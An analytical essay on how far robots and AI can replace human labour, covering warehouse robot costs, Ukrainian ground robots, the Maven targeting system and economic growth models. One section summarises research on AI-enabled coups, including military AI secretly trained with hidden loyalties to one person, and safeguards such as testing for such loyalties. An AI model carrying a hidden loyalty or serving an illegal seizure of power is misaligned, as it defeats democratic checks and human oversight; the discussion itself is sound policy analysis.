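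The number of robots in use, or the hours they run, is a poor measure of how much labour they replace. In October 2026, Agibot proposed a better measure, described in PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. If the benchmark is a skilled worker, the result is in human hours.

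Take a robot that works at 40 percent of human speed, as at ZhaoFeng. Running 24 hours a day, it would produce

24 × 0.4 = 9.6 human hours of output a day

Suppose that charging, repairs and line stoppages take four hours a day. The robot then runs for 20 hours and does as much work as a person does in 8 hours. Suppose also that one person looks after ten robots, which seems reasonable if each fails about twice an hour. Each robot then needs 2 hours of human work a day, so it saves a net 6 hours. Over a seven-day week that comes to 42 hours, so one such robot replaces about one full-time worker.

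Agility plans to sell its new Digit for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five-year life that the company assumes, the robot would cost $400,000, or $219 a day. If it does the equivalent of 6 hours of human work a day, each of those hours costs about $37. Sankar puts the full cost of an American warehouse worker at $24 to $28 an hour, so the robot would be more expensive. It would need to work at a little over half of human speed to match the worker's cost.

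The table changes one assumption at a time to show how each affects costs. It is not an estimate for either robot, because it combines ZhaoFeng's speed with Digit's price.

| Case | Net human hours per working day | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the robot, as above | 6 | $37 |
| Renting it at $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 fee | 6 | $49 |
| Three-year life instead of five | 6 | $50 |
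| One eight-hour shift, five days a week | 2.4 | $128 |
| Purchase price of $30,000 | 6 | $21 |
| Full human speed | 18 | $12 |

The cost of a robot's work depends more on its speed and the hours it runs than on its purchase price. A robot that works one shift a day costs more than three times as much per hour as one that works almost continuously, and many warehouses do not have enough work for a night shift. Cutting the price from $200,000 to $30,000 lowers the hourly cost by less than half, because the charge for software and maintenance stays the same. Sankar calculates that a rented Digit robot matches the cost of warehouse labour at roughly 330 hours a month, or about two shifts a day, but he treats an hour of robot time as equal to an hour of human work.

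The five-year life is also uncertain. In 2025, Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment, most of which is deployed robots. Sankar takes this as a sign that older models are going out of use early. In China, where factory wages are much lower than in the United States, a robot has to be cheaper or faster to compete.

### Robots that build robots

Today's robot prices and speeds would matter much less if an AGI could run robots that build more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that physical production could then grow in three stages, far faster than it ever has.

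In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A person with a camera and an earpiece could repair a pump she had never seen, because an AI would watch and tell her which bolt to loosen. AI would also design the factories and plan the work. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and factories full of robots make the parts for more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this system could double about once a year with existing physical technology. The last and by far the most speculative stage is nanotechnology, with tiny machines that copy themselves in days or weeks.

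*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar doubling time by a more exact method. It uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and machines it holds. Binder replaced the workers with robots and chips, then used a method devised by John von Neumann to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

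A single industry that makes its own equipment shows the principle. Suppose that it needs $87 of equipment to produce $100 of goods a year, and that materials, energy and worn-out machines use up $40 of the $100. The remaining $60 can buy more equipment, so the industry grows at a rate of

60 ÷ 87 ≈ 69 percent a year

With continuous reinvestment, that is enough to double it in a year. Binder thinks today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have no workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. In his calculation, robots and chips make up a small share of total output, and even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result. Even allowing for construction time, the doubling time is well under two years.

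This calculation assumes full automation, which requires robots that can do all the work. Binder argues that hardware is no obstacle. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through machines. Amputees farm and weld with a simple two-part hook. If a human mind can do skilled work through such crude tools, an AI with comparable abilities should manage it too. This is a strong argument that robots can do the work, but it shows less about speed and cost. Binder notes that remote control was worth its cost only where a person could not be present.

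He also estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. Under the assumptions in the cost example above, including $36,000 a year for upkeep, it would take about a year. Most of the difference comes from the robot's speed and its need for supervision. An AGI might make the robot faster and reduce the supervision it needs.

### How quickly robots could replace the physical workforce

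The tenfold increase in the first stage looks too high if it has to come mainly from better instructions. A skilled worker at ZhaoFeng needs 15 seconds to load a part, and no advice will get that down to 1.5. AI could free office staff for physical work, but even if all of the world's billion or so knowledge workers switched, they would add less than 40 percent to the 2.6 billion people in other jobs. For a tenfold increase, each worker would still have to produce about seven times as much as before. Better machines and better-organised factories could provide some of that, but building them also takes time and labour.

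If each humanoid robot could do one person's work and their number doubled every year, they could replace a workforce of 2.6 billion in about 16 years. Manufacturers shipped only about 43,500 humanoids from the start of 2025 to June 2026, so matching that workforce would take almost 16 doublings. Doubling every six months would shorten the time to about 8 years. At the 9 percent annual growth of today's industrial robots, it would take more than 125 years.

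Market forecasts already assume that humanoids will multiply about this fast without AGI. IDC expects shipments of more than 750,000 in 2030, which means doubling about every 11 months from 2025. Bank of America forecasts 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *Los robots humanoides están por llegar al trabajo*, which means doubling about every 13 months. On IDC's path, the world would have around 1.4 million humanoids at the end of 2030, one for about every 1,800 people in physical work. If the number then doubled every year, it would reach 2.6 billion, or about one per worker, in about 2041.

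Even the early part of this path may not happen. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers estimates of robot demand inherently speculative. The research firm Gartner predicts that through 2028 fewer than 20 companies will use humanoid robots in production in manufacturing or supply chains. Agility's factory could build up to 10,000 robots a year, according to The Robot Report, but the company plans to have only about 7,000 working in 2030. For now, the robots' abilities and cost limit Agility more than its manufacturing capacity does.

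If an AGI removed those limits, demand for humanoids would soon exceed supply, and manufacturers would run short of parts. Every humanoid needs motors, gears and sensors for dozens of joints, and a processor to run its AI. A small industry can double each year by buying a little more of what suppliers already make. Once it uses most of the world's output of precision gears, it can grow only as fast as new gear factories open. Trade restrictions can slow it further. Chinese firms make almost all low-cost humanoids, and ABI Research expects US import restrictions to cause a shortage of them for universities and start-ups.

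A crash programme could skip some of the early doublings. Carmakers produce about 90 million vehicles a year, and each contains motors, batteries, electronics and far more metal than a humanoid robot. If a tenth of that industry switched to making robots, one in place of each car, it would build 9 million a year. Musk's target for Optimus is 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, and he told investors that reaching it would take at least another year. That rate would exceed the output IDC expects from the whole world in 2030.

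Binder estimates that after an AGI arrived, the economy's overall production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four. The number of robots would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, equal to about 1 percent of the number of people doing physical work. He thinks factories might hire more people during the boom, because investors would need workers to build the machines.

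Robots can also help build robots while people still do some of the steps. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has for decades used its own robot arms to help make new ones, while people still mine the metal, make the chips and install the finished machines. Binder argues that if people had to do only one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This assumes freed workers can move to the remaining tasks, and that those tasks do not limit production in some other way.

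## Can machines take the place of soldiers and military staff?

Military ground robots have to cross mud and shell craters under threat of attack by enemy drones, while factory and warehouse robots work on flat floors in relative safety. Armies may still accept a slow and unreliable machine if it keeps a soldier out of danger. The best evidence on how much of a soldier's work machines can do comes from Ukraine, which has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022 and is short of troops.

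### What ground robots do in Ukraine

Small drones that pilots steer through an onboard camera make it very dangerous to drive a truck near the front. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies travel the last kilometres in smaller and smaller vehicles and finally on soldiers' backs. Ground robots, most of which look like flatbed trolleys on tracks, now cover much of that stretch.

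Ukraine's Defence Ministry recorded 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, and the number rose every month in between, according to *112,000 missions since start of year* (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports a total of 31,398 for October. That is about a thousand missions a day along a front of some 1,200 kilometres.

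These totals exclude failures because units log only successful missions. Units also have a reason to overcount, since each successful mission earns points they can spend on equipment. Much of the growth came from more units using robots. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that the number of units using them rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. That works out to 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, or about two a day.

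Ground robots already substitute for soldiers in haulage, which is most of the robots' work. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users, about 95 percent of ground-robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and only 2 percent are combat. Bidochko reports that the brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. Soldiers carry 40 to 50 kilograms each on such trips, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*. At that load, moving 300 tons would take them 6,000 to 7,500 trips.

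Estimates of the share of wounded soldiers evacuated by robots vary widely. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now do all its battlefield evacuations. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) puts their share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3 percent. The second figure probably includes the many ambulance journeys farther from the front, where robots aren't needed.

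In late 2025, a Ukrainian robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days with no infantry present, though soldiers controlled it remotely and serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours (Kirichenko, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, 2026). The achievement is hard to judge without knowing how often Russian troops attacked the position. Robots have also taken part in assaults, including one described by Mykola Zinkevych, commander of the armed-robot unit NC13, in LB.ua's *Вдалося імітувати атаку штурмової групи* (2026). The robots took prisoners, but infantry still had to hold the position, which they occupied 15 minutes later without firing a shot.

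Robots can also simulate an infantry assault. During Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive near the town of Lyman in autumn 2026, NC13 fitted two grenade launchers to a robot packed with explosives. The robot fired at a Russian position, then drove into it and blew up. Zinkevych says Russian soldiers repeatedly mistook this for the start of an infantry assault and left.

### Has the Third Army Corps replaced a third of its infantry?

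The 3rd Assault Brigade belongs to the Third Army Corps, whose commander at the time, Andrii Biletskyi, wanted to take a third of its infantry off the front line in 2026 and use ground robots instead. He thought robots might eventually replace up to half of the infantry but ruled out replacing all of it, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Заміна піхоти на роботів* (2026). *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) points out that this is one corps' goal, not a target for the whole army. Biletskyi has since taken charge of a grouping of three corps, and Dmytro Rohoziuk now commands the Third Army Corps, according to *Dmytro Rohoziuk becomes new commander of Third Army Corps, says Biletskyi*.

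The corps's deadline for cutting its front-line numbers has moved. 24 Канал's *НРК до осені мають замінити 30% людей на фронті* (2026) reports that in June the deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, said the corps had orders to cut the number of people at the front edge by 30 percent by autumn. At the end of August, one of NC13's company commanders was still working towards 30 percent by the end of the year, according to 24 Канал's *Це наш амбітний план* (2026). That autumn, Novyny.LIVE's *Операція "Вівальді"* (2026) reported that robots had already let the corps cut its front-line infantry by 30 percent.

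That last report is weak evidence that the corps has met its goal. The 30 percent figure is the outlet's paraphrase of Zhorin, and the article gives no headcount, starting date or method. His direct quotes are about the future, when he thinks robots could take over about 70 percent of an infantryman's tasks at the line of contact.

The corps's brigades are below full strength, and aerial drones have taken over much of the killing. Either could also explain why it has fewer infantry at the front. Biletskyi says the infantry does only 10 percent of the tasks it did before aerial drones became widespread, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. Comparing similar stretches of front with and without ground robots would help separate these causes. Where the soldiers went also matters, because a corps that moves infantry into workshops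 and control rooms employs as many people as before.

NC13's estimate of the soldiers it has replaced seems too high for a similar reason. In RBC-Ukraine's *Роботи не кровоточать* (2026), Zinkevych says the unit completed 419 strike missions in nine months, and the same work would have taken about 6,000 infantry, assault troops or scouts. That is about 14 people per mission. But the unit completed only about three missions every two days, and soldiers who survived one mission could have gone on another. The 6,000 therefore seems to include the same soldiers more than once. The missions would have taken far fewer soldiers, though some would have died.

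### Losses, terrain and failed missions

Ground robots are easy to destroy. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that its drones hit 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026 and that it checked video of each strike, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). Ukraine's own robots face the same danger. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him back alive. Small Wars Journal gives a price of $10,000 to $30,000 for an armed robot that held a position. At that price, the six lost robots would have cost $60,000 to $180,000. Few commanders would hesitate to pay that to save a soldier, and sending rescue teams on foot could have led to several deaths.

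One Ukrainian battalion reported worse results, with its robots failing to reach wounded soldiers in four out of five attempts, according to The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield* (2026). At that rate, each successful evacuation takes five attempts on average, while the wounded wait. The Defence Ministry's totals leave out failed missions, so they can't be used to tell whether this battalion is typical.

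Soldiers may also have to walk several kilometres under threat from drones to recover a robot that gets stuck in mud or runs out of battery, according to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*. Each trip exposes them to the danger the robot was supposed to remove. An armed robot also needs fresh batteries and ammunition to stay out for long.

Fighting inside buildings and trenches is harder still for machines. The Jerusalem Post reports that ground robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a building or trench as an infantry team can, though they can sometimes kill the people inside. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators used two armed ground robots and three aerial drones to kill all five Russian soldiers in a few small buildings near Dobropillya, without sending in troops. But someone still has to search the rooms,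 find any hidden survivors and stay there afterwards.

Many Ukrainian officers expect robots to support the infantry without replacing it. Lev Pashko, chief of staff of the Azov brigade, calls them "workhorses" in razomua.media's *A robot doesn't bleed*. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, says robots already keep some people off the front line but are not good enough to replace people at scale. Evidence from 2026 supports this view, as robots substitute for porters and stretcher-bearers but complement the infantry by bringing the supplies it needs to hold its positions.

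### The people behind each machine

A remote-controlled robot moves a soldier's work to a safer place, but someone still has to do it. The Kyiv Independent quotes the rule "To command a UGV (uncrewed ground vehicle), you need a crew." The Jerusalem Post describes NC13's operators at screens in a command centre and its mechanics in a workshop near the front, but does not say how many of each are needed to run one robot.

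In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that three Ukrainian attack drones normally needed nine people, but that software from the company Swarmer, which lets the drones coordinate with one another, cut this to three: a planner, an operator and a navigator. Larger drones need far more people, and can need more than an aircraft with a pilot on board. In 2011 the US Air Force told the Los Angeles Times that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, while an F-16 fighter mission took fewer than 100.

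The number of people per ground robot can be written as

people per robot = C/m + r

where C is the number of people in the control team, m is how many robots the team controls at once, and r is the number of mechanics per robot. The table borrows the control team of three from the aerial drones and assumes one mechanic for every two robots.

| How the robots are controlled | Control staff per robot | Mechanics per robot | People per robot |
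|---|---|---|---|
| One team for each robot | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| One team for three robots | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One team for ten robots | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A supply run on foot usually takes two or three people, according to NC13's soldiers. In the first row of the table, a robot that makes one such run a night uses more labour than it saves, but it saves labour if it carries heavier loads or makes several runs. According to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, a robot can carry up to 450 pounds (204 kilograms) per mission, about as much as four and a half soldiers. Units average two missions a day, or up to nine soldiers' loads. If a soldier makes one trip a day, a unit with more than nine people working on its robots saves no carrying labour, though it still keeps soldiers from making the dangerous trips.

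The robot that held a position for 45 days needed someone to watch its cameras day and night. That takes two operators working 12-hour shifts with no days off, or 4.2 working normal forty-hour weeks, the same as any desk staffed around the clock. Mechanics also have to service the robot.

On a national scale, the labour saved is still tiny. A thousand missions a day replace perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 soldiers' trips. President Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine's forces numbered 880,000, so even if every trip took a soldier's whole day, robots would do the work of only about 0.3 percent of them. But the trips are among the most dangerous work in the army, and Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine's General Staff credits ground robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 percent. If that is roughly right, robots add more to Ukraine's labour supply by preventing casualties than by doing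 soldiers' work.

Operators are also scarce. The 3rd Assault Brigade's school for ground-robot operators has an eight-month waiting list, according to *UGV is expensive hardware, but compared to human life, it costs pennies*. Training can take a few months, and Open Forum's *Metal goes first* reports that some brigades cannot spare soldiers from the front for that long. Ukraine received 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, so training operators evidently takes longer than getting the robots.

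### One operator for several robots

How many robots one operator can manage depends on how often each of them needs help. If a robot can run for N minutes on its own and then needs I minutes of attention, one operator can handle at most

1 + N/I

robots. An operator who has to steer constantly can run only one. If each robot drives for 18 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one operator can run ten, provided that they do not all need help at once. Robots with the same software are likely to get stuck in the same kind of mud, and an ambush can hit a whole convoy, so in practice the number would be lower.

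For ground robots, N is still close to zero on most missions. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground-robot department at Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology cluster, told UNITED24 Media that the operator is still central to how the robots work. Some robots now have software that detects people and movement at long range, but it is meant to help the operator, according to Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

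The most advanced test so far seems to be one by the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard. UA.News reports that the regiment's robot drove nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without an operator steering it. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model, and the robot used cameras and sensors to stay on course and detect obstacles. This is the regiment's own account of a single mission. The software did not replace the operator, but it made the work easier by leaving the operator free to watch for mines and drones.

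Driving off-road is hard because the ground keeps changing. According to Noone, the sensors are getting cheaper, but even machines with the latest vision systems have trouble with the churned-up ground between the armies. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that designers must choose between a powerful onboard computer, which makes each robot more expensive, and a remote one, which needs a radio link that the enemy can attack.

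Remote control has the same weakness. Ukraine's robots rely heavily on Starlink, a satellite internet service that is harder to jam than ordinary radio. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block it. If they succeed, Ukraine will need autonomy just to keep its robots moving. Tollast expects Ukraine will probably solve the problem eventually. Aerial drones on both sides are already becoming more autonomous because the air has fewer obstacles.

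Even full autonomy would not bring the number of people per robot to zero. With one team for ten robots, mechanics make up most of the 0.8 people per robot in the table. Reducing that number much further would require robots that can repair other robots.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Armies also employ many people who never fire a weapon, such as intelligence analysts, planners and supply officers. Much of their work is mental work done at a computer. The best-known example of AI doing such work is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the US military. It gathers satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map, uses AI to mark possible targets, and sends each one through the approval steps to a unit that can attack it.

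*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of CSET, examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. It reports that in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the corps' targeting team of about 20 people matched the efficiency of the team of about 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If this result carried over to war, Maven would let one person do the targeting work of a hundred.

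The comparison does not isolate Maven's effect, though, because it sets an exercise against a real invasion two decades earlier, and sensors, networks and ordinary software had all improved in between. It covers how quickly a team could process targets and provides little evidence of how many of those targets were correct. The figure of 20 also excludes the engineers who maintain the system and the analysts elsewhere who supply it with information.

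A narrower comparison gives a much lower figure. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), a Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, a member of the corps estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. If a team of 2,000 became 2.7 times as productive, as he did, 750 people could do its work. The reduction for a whole headquarters could be larger, because Maven also helps offices pass information to each other faster, but one officer's estimate for his own task is easier to interpret than a comparison across twenty years.

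Manson also reported that people in the corps identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. These figures are from 2024, and the software has probably improved since. Because Maven made these errors, the corps had people check its suggestions, and this part of the work grows as the system makes more of them.

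The US military used Maven in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Washington Post reported that planners had used Maven to suggest and rank targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools helped staff sort through data in seconds and that people always made the final decision on what to shoot. The campaign shows that Maven can support a very large operation. It does not confirm the ratio of 20 to 2,000, because planners can prepare the opening strikes of a war months ahead, and the number of targets does not show how many people selected and checked them.

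An army can also use the time saved to attack more targets instead of employing fewer people. The 18th Airborne Corps set a goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a team of 20 divided these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### What US rules require of human judgement

The main American rule on such decisions is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

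The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though people often read it that way. How much human judgement is appropriate depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings, and a commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then chooses its own targets. The directive also requires realistic testing, training for operators and compliance with the law of war.

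Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops use them. Some systems are exempt, including those that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, because a person could not react fast enough to approve each shot. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

The rule therefore does little to preserve jobs, because the responsible person it keeps in the process could be in charge of one weapon or a hundred. It is also a department policy rather than a law, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, and it does not bind other countries.

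### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

If armies needed fewer people per weapon, politics would change as well as war. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the need for human cooperation has long limited what rulers can do. Someone who wants to seize power illegally, or keep it after losing an election, needs soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the country. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but troops did not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

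AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could order military AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally. Someone involved in building the systems could secretly train them to serve someone else, and every copy would have the same hidden loyalty. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking. Small forces have often seized a capital while everyone else hesitated, so the machines would not have to defeat the whole army.

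Ukraine's experience suggests that robots still depend on operators, mechanics and planners, who can refuse to cooperate. At more than one person per robot, a ruler with a robot army would need about as many willing helpers as before. This is a good reason to think that the danger of a ruler replacing soldiers with robots is small with today's machines. That reason becomes weaker as each team controls more robots, since a ruler who needs 500 people instead of 10,000 can choose them for their loyalty. An operator at a screen may also find it easier to fire on a crowd than a soldier standing in front of it would.

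Another objection is that soldiers were never a very reliable check. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government found other commanders who would. Armies have also carried out many coups. Machines that obeyed only lawful orders might protect a democracy better than soldiers do, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building military AI this way. They also want independent experts to test systems for hidden loyalties, and governments to make sure no single person controls a large share of their automated forces.

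These safeguards work only if people agree to them before the machines enter service and someone can verify what a model has learned. They must also specify in advance what a machine should do when it is unclear whether an order is lawful, as it often is during a coup. When thousands of soldiers face such an order, each decides whether to obey, and a ruler cannot be sure how many will. Copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so a ruler could test one beforehand and know what the rest would do.

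## If AI labour were plentiful, what would still limit output?

Ground robots still need crews, and a person still has to accept most of the work that office AI produces. If AI and robots took over nearly all of this work, and firms could buy as much of their labour as they wanted, economic models consistently predict that output would rise, but the estimated increase ranges from about a fifth to a hundredfold. The estimates differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about which tasks people would still do and how much the rest of production depends on those tasks.

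### A workforce that grows with investment

In a common textbook model, output depends on labour and capital:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

In a simple model where output depends on labour, machines and how productively the economy uses them, doubling the machines alone raises output by only about 23 percent, because the same workers have to use them all. Doubling labour and machines together doubles output. Since investment cannot add workers, each further machine adds less than the one before unless technology improves.

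In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu count AI workers as labour, so investment can add to labour as well as capital. Because both grow together, the returns on investment no longer diminish. In steady growth, the growth rate is proportional to the share of output saved, divided by the cost of an AI worker raised to the power 0.7. Halving that cost would raise growth by about 62 percent, for example from 20 to 32 percent a year.

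They call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the rate in today's rich countries. With US figures for labour and capital, their model reaches that rate if an AI worker costs no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output saved. They put the cost at about $15,000, using Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain's computing power, so saving 20 percent would be enough. However, they seem to have divided three years of a chip's work by its cost and treated the result as one year's. Correcting this gives about $37,500 per worker and a required saving rate of 38 percent, which is high but close to what some East Asian countries have managed. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, the model does not reach 30 percent growth at the chip prices they used. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies and the rise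 in chip prices that so much demand would cause. Falling hardware prices work in the other direction.

AI could also do research, which makes every worker and machine more productive. New ideas get harder to find, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate as long as doubling all physical inputs raises output by more than about 60 percent. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century.

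*GATE* models the same loop, in which AI raises output and the economy spends some of the extra output on more AI. It adds costs for expanding chip or factory capacity quickly, and users can include an input that no investment can increase, such as land. Users can also choose whether displaced workers all move to tasks that AI cannot yet do or never work again. The model assumes that a planner invests as is best for consumers in the long run, which real companies and governments may not do.

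### Weak links

The textbook production function unrealistically implies that unlimited labour would produce unlimited output even with a single machine, because its elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, instead combine tasks with a σ well below 1, which makes each task a weak link that production cannot do without.

The effect is easiest to see when σ is one half. Divide all tasks into those that AI takes over, in quantity X, and the rest, in quantity Z. Output then follows

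1/Y = a/X + b/Z

where a and b are fixed weights. The share of the right-hand side that comes from a/X equals the share of total spending that goes on the AI's tasks, s. If AI makes X unlimited, a/X disappears and the right-hand side falls to 1 − s of what it was. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), as in Amdahl's law. For any σ below 1, the factor is

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

provided that the supply of everything else stays fixed.

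| Tasks in unlimited supply | Share of costs | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| An illustrative group | 30% | 1.17 times | 1.43 times | 2.9 times |
| Half of all paid work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything | 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use the third row as a rough stand-in for all thinking work. About two thirds of US income goes to labour, and they assume half of that share pays for work that could be done at a computer. If σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, an unlimited supply of this work would raise output by less than a fifth.

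Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar formula but get much higher results. With 90 percent of tasks automated and σ at one half, they find that output could rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold, because they let people and other resources move from the automated tasks to the remaining tenth, which then gets ten times as much of everything. The tenfold figure is correct in the short run, since an accountant whose work disappears cannot immediately become an electrician. Over twenty years her successors could train as electricians, so the hundredfold figure is correct for longer periods. Even so, it requires an almost unlimited supply of AI, and the available chips and electricity would run short long before that.

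How low σ is matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it directly for tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, along with newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for tasks, because firms automate more tasks when wages rise, which raises the measured elasticity. They also note that the share of US business income that pays for computing equipment fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to about 3 percent, even though chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If abundant computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it.

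But this evidence, like the other estimates of σ, comes from machines that do only a narrow range of tasks. People still have to decide what a spreadsheet should calculate. A more general AI might take over that decision too, which would remove a weak link.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation to estimate how fast weak links disappear. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least about a hundred essential tasks for each industry they studied, then to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in different decades. For US private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

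A modelling study based partly on government productivity data found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from using these machines for more and more tasks. The model implies that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth since then.

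These results rely heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the machines' minimum lead over people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The figures have also changed since a talk in February 2026, when the lead was 5 points according to Balsinde's summary in *Past Automation and Future*. The March paper warns that its numbers may change again.

Their model of the future assumes that automation speeds up research, which improves machines and lets them take over more tasks. In the slow version, machines improve at the rate they have across private business. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve at the rate they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Each version has three possible endings: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks permanently, or the human share shrinks towards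 zero without reaching it.

| | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Explosion | at least 75 years away, if ever | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slow version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed at its present rate. The three outcomes look the same for about 75 years, so no one could use growth figures from the next few decades to tell which was coming. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from a May talk, charts somewhat faster growth than the March version, with 13 percent in place of nearly 10.

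The "explosion" is income becoming infinite at a certain date. This could not happen in reality, so it means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. Whether it occurs depends on the strength of the feedback between output and research, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes. Φ is about 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one. A slightly higher rate of automation would raise Φ above 1 in the slow version, but would hardly change income in 2060.

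Neither the fast version nor the slow one looks quite right for the next few decades. The fast version starts with growth at about twice the actual US rate, and the slow version assumes that AI will be no more general than tractors or earlier software.

### Is the assumed pace too slow?

At the historical average rate of 1.7 percent a year, machines would need about 41 years to take over half of the tasks that people still do. For AI to take over nine tenths of them within 15 years would require a rate of about 15 percent a year, nine times the average. Optimists about AI expect something like this, and the model's data cannot rule it out because they end in 2023 for private business and in 2017 for several industries, before AI agents could do much work.

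*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a model in which new ideas improve machines in every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey argues that a growth economist of ten years ago would recognise all the model's parts. He expects inventors to concentrate on whatever holds production back, because that is most profitable. They probably do, but the prospect of profit has not guaranteed success. Childcare and house repairs have been expensive for decades, and machines still do little of either.

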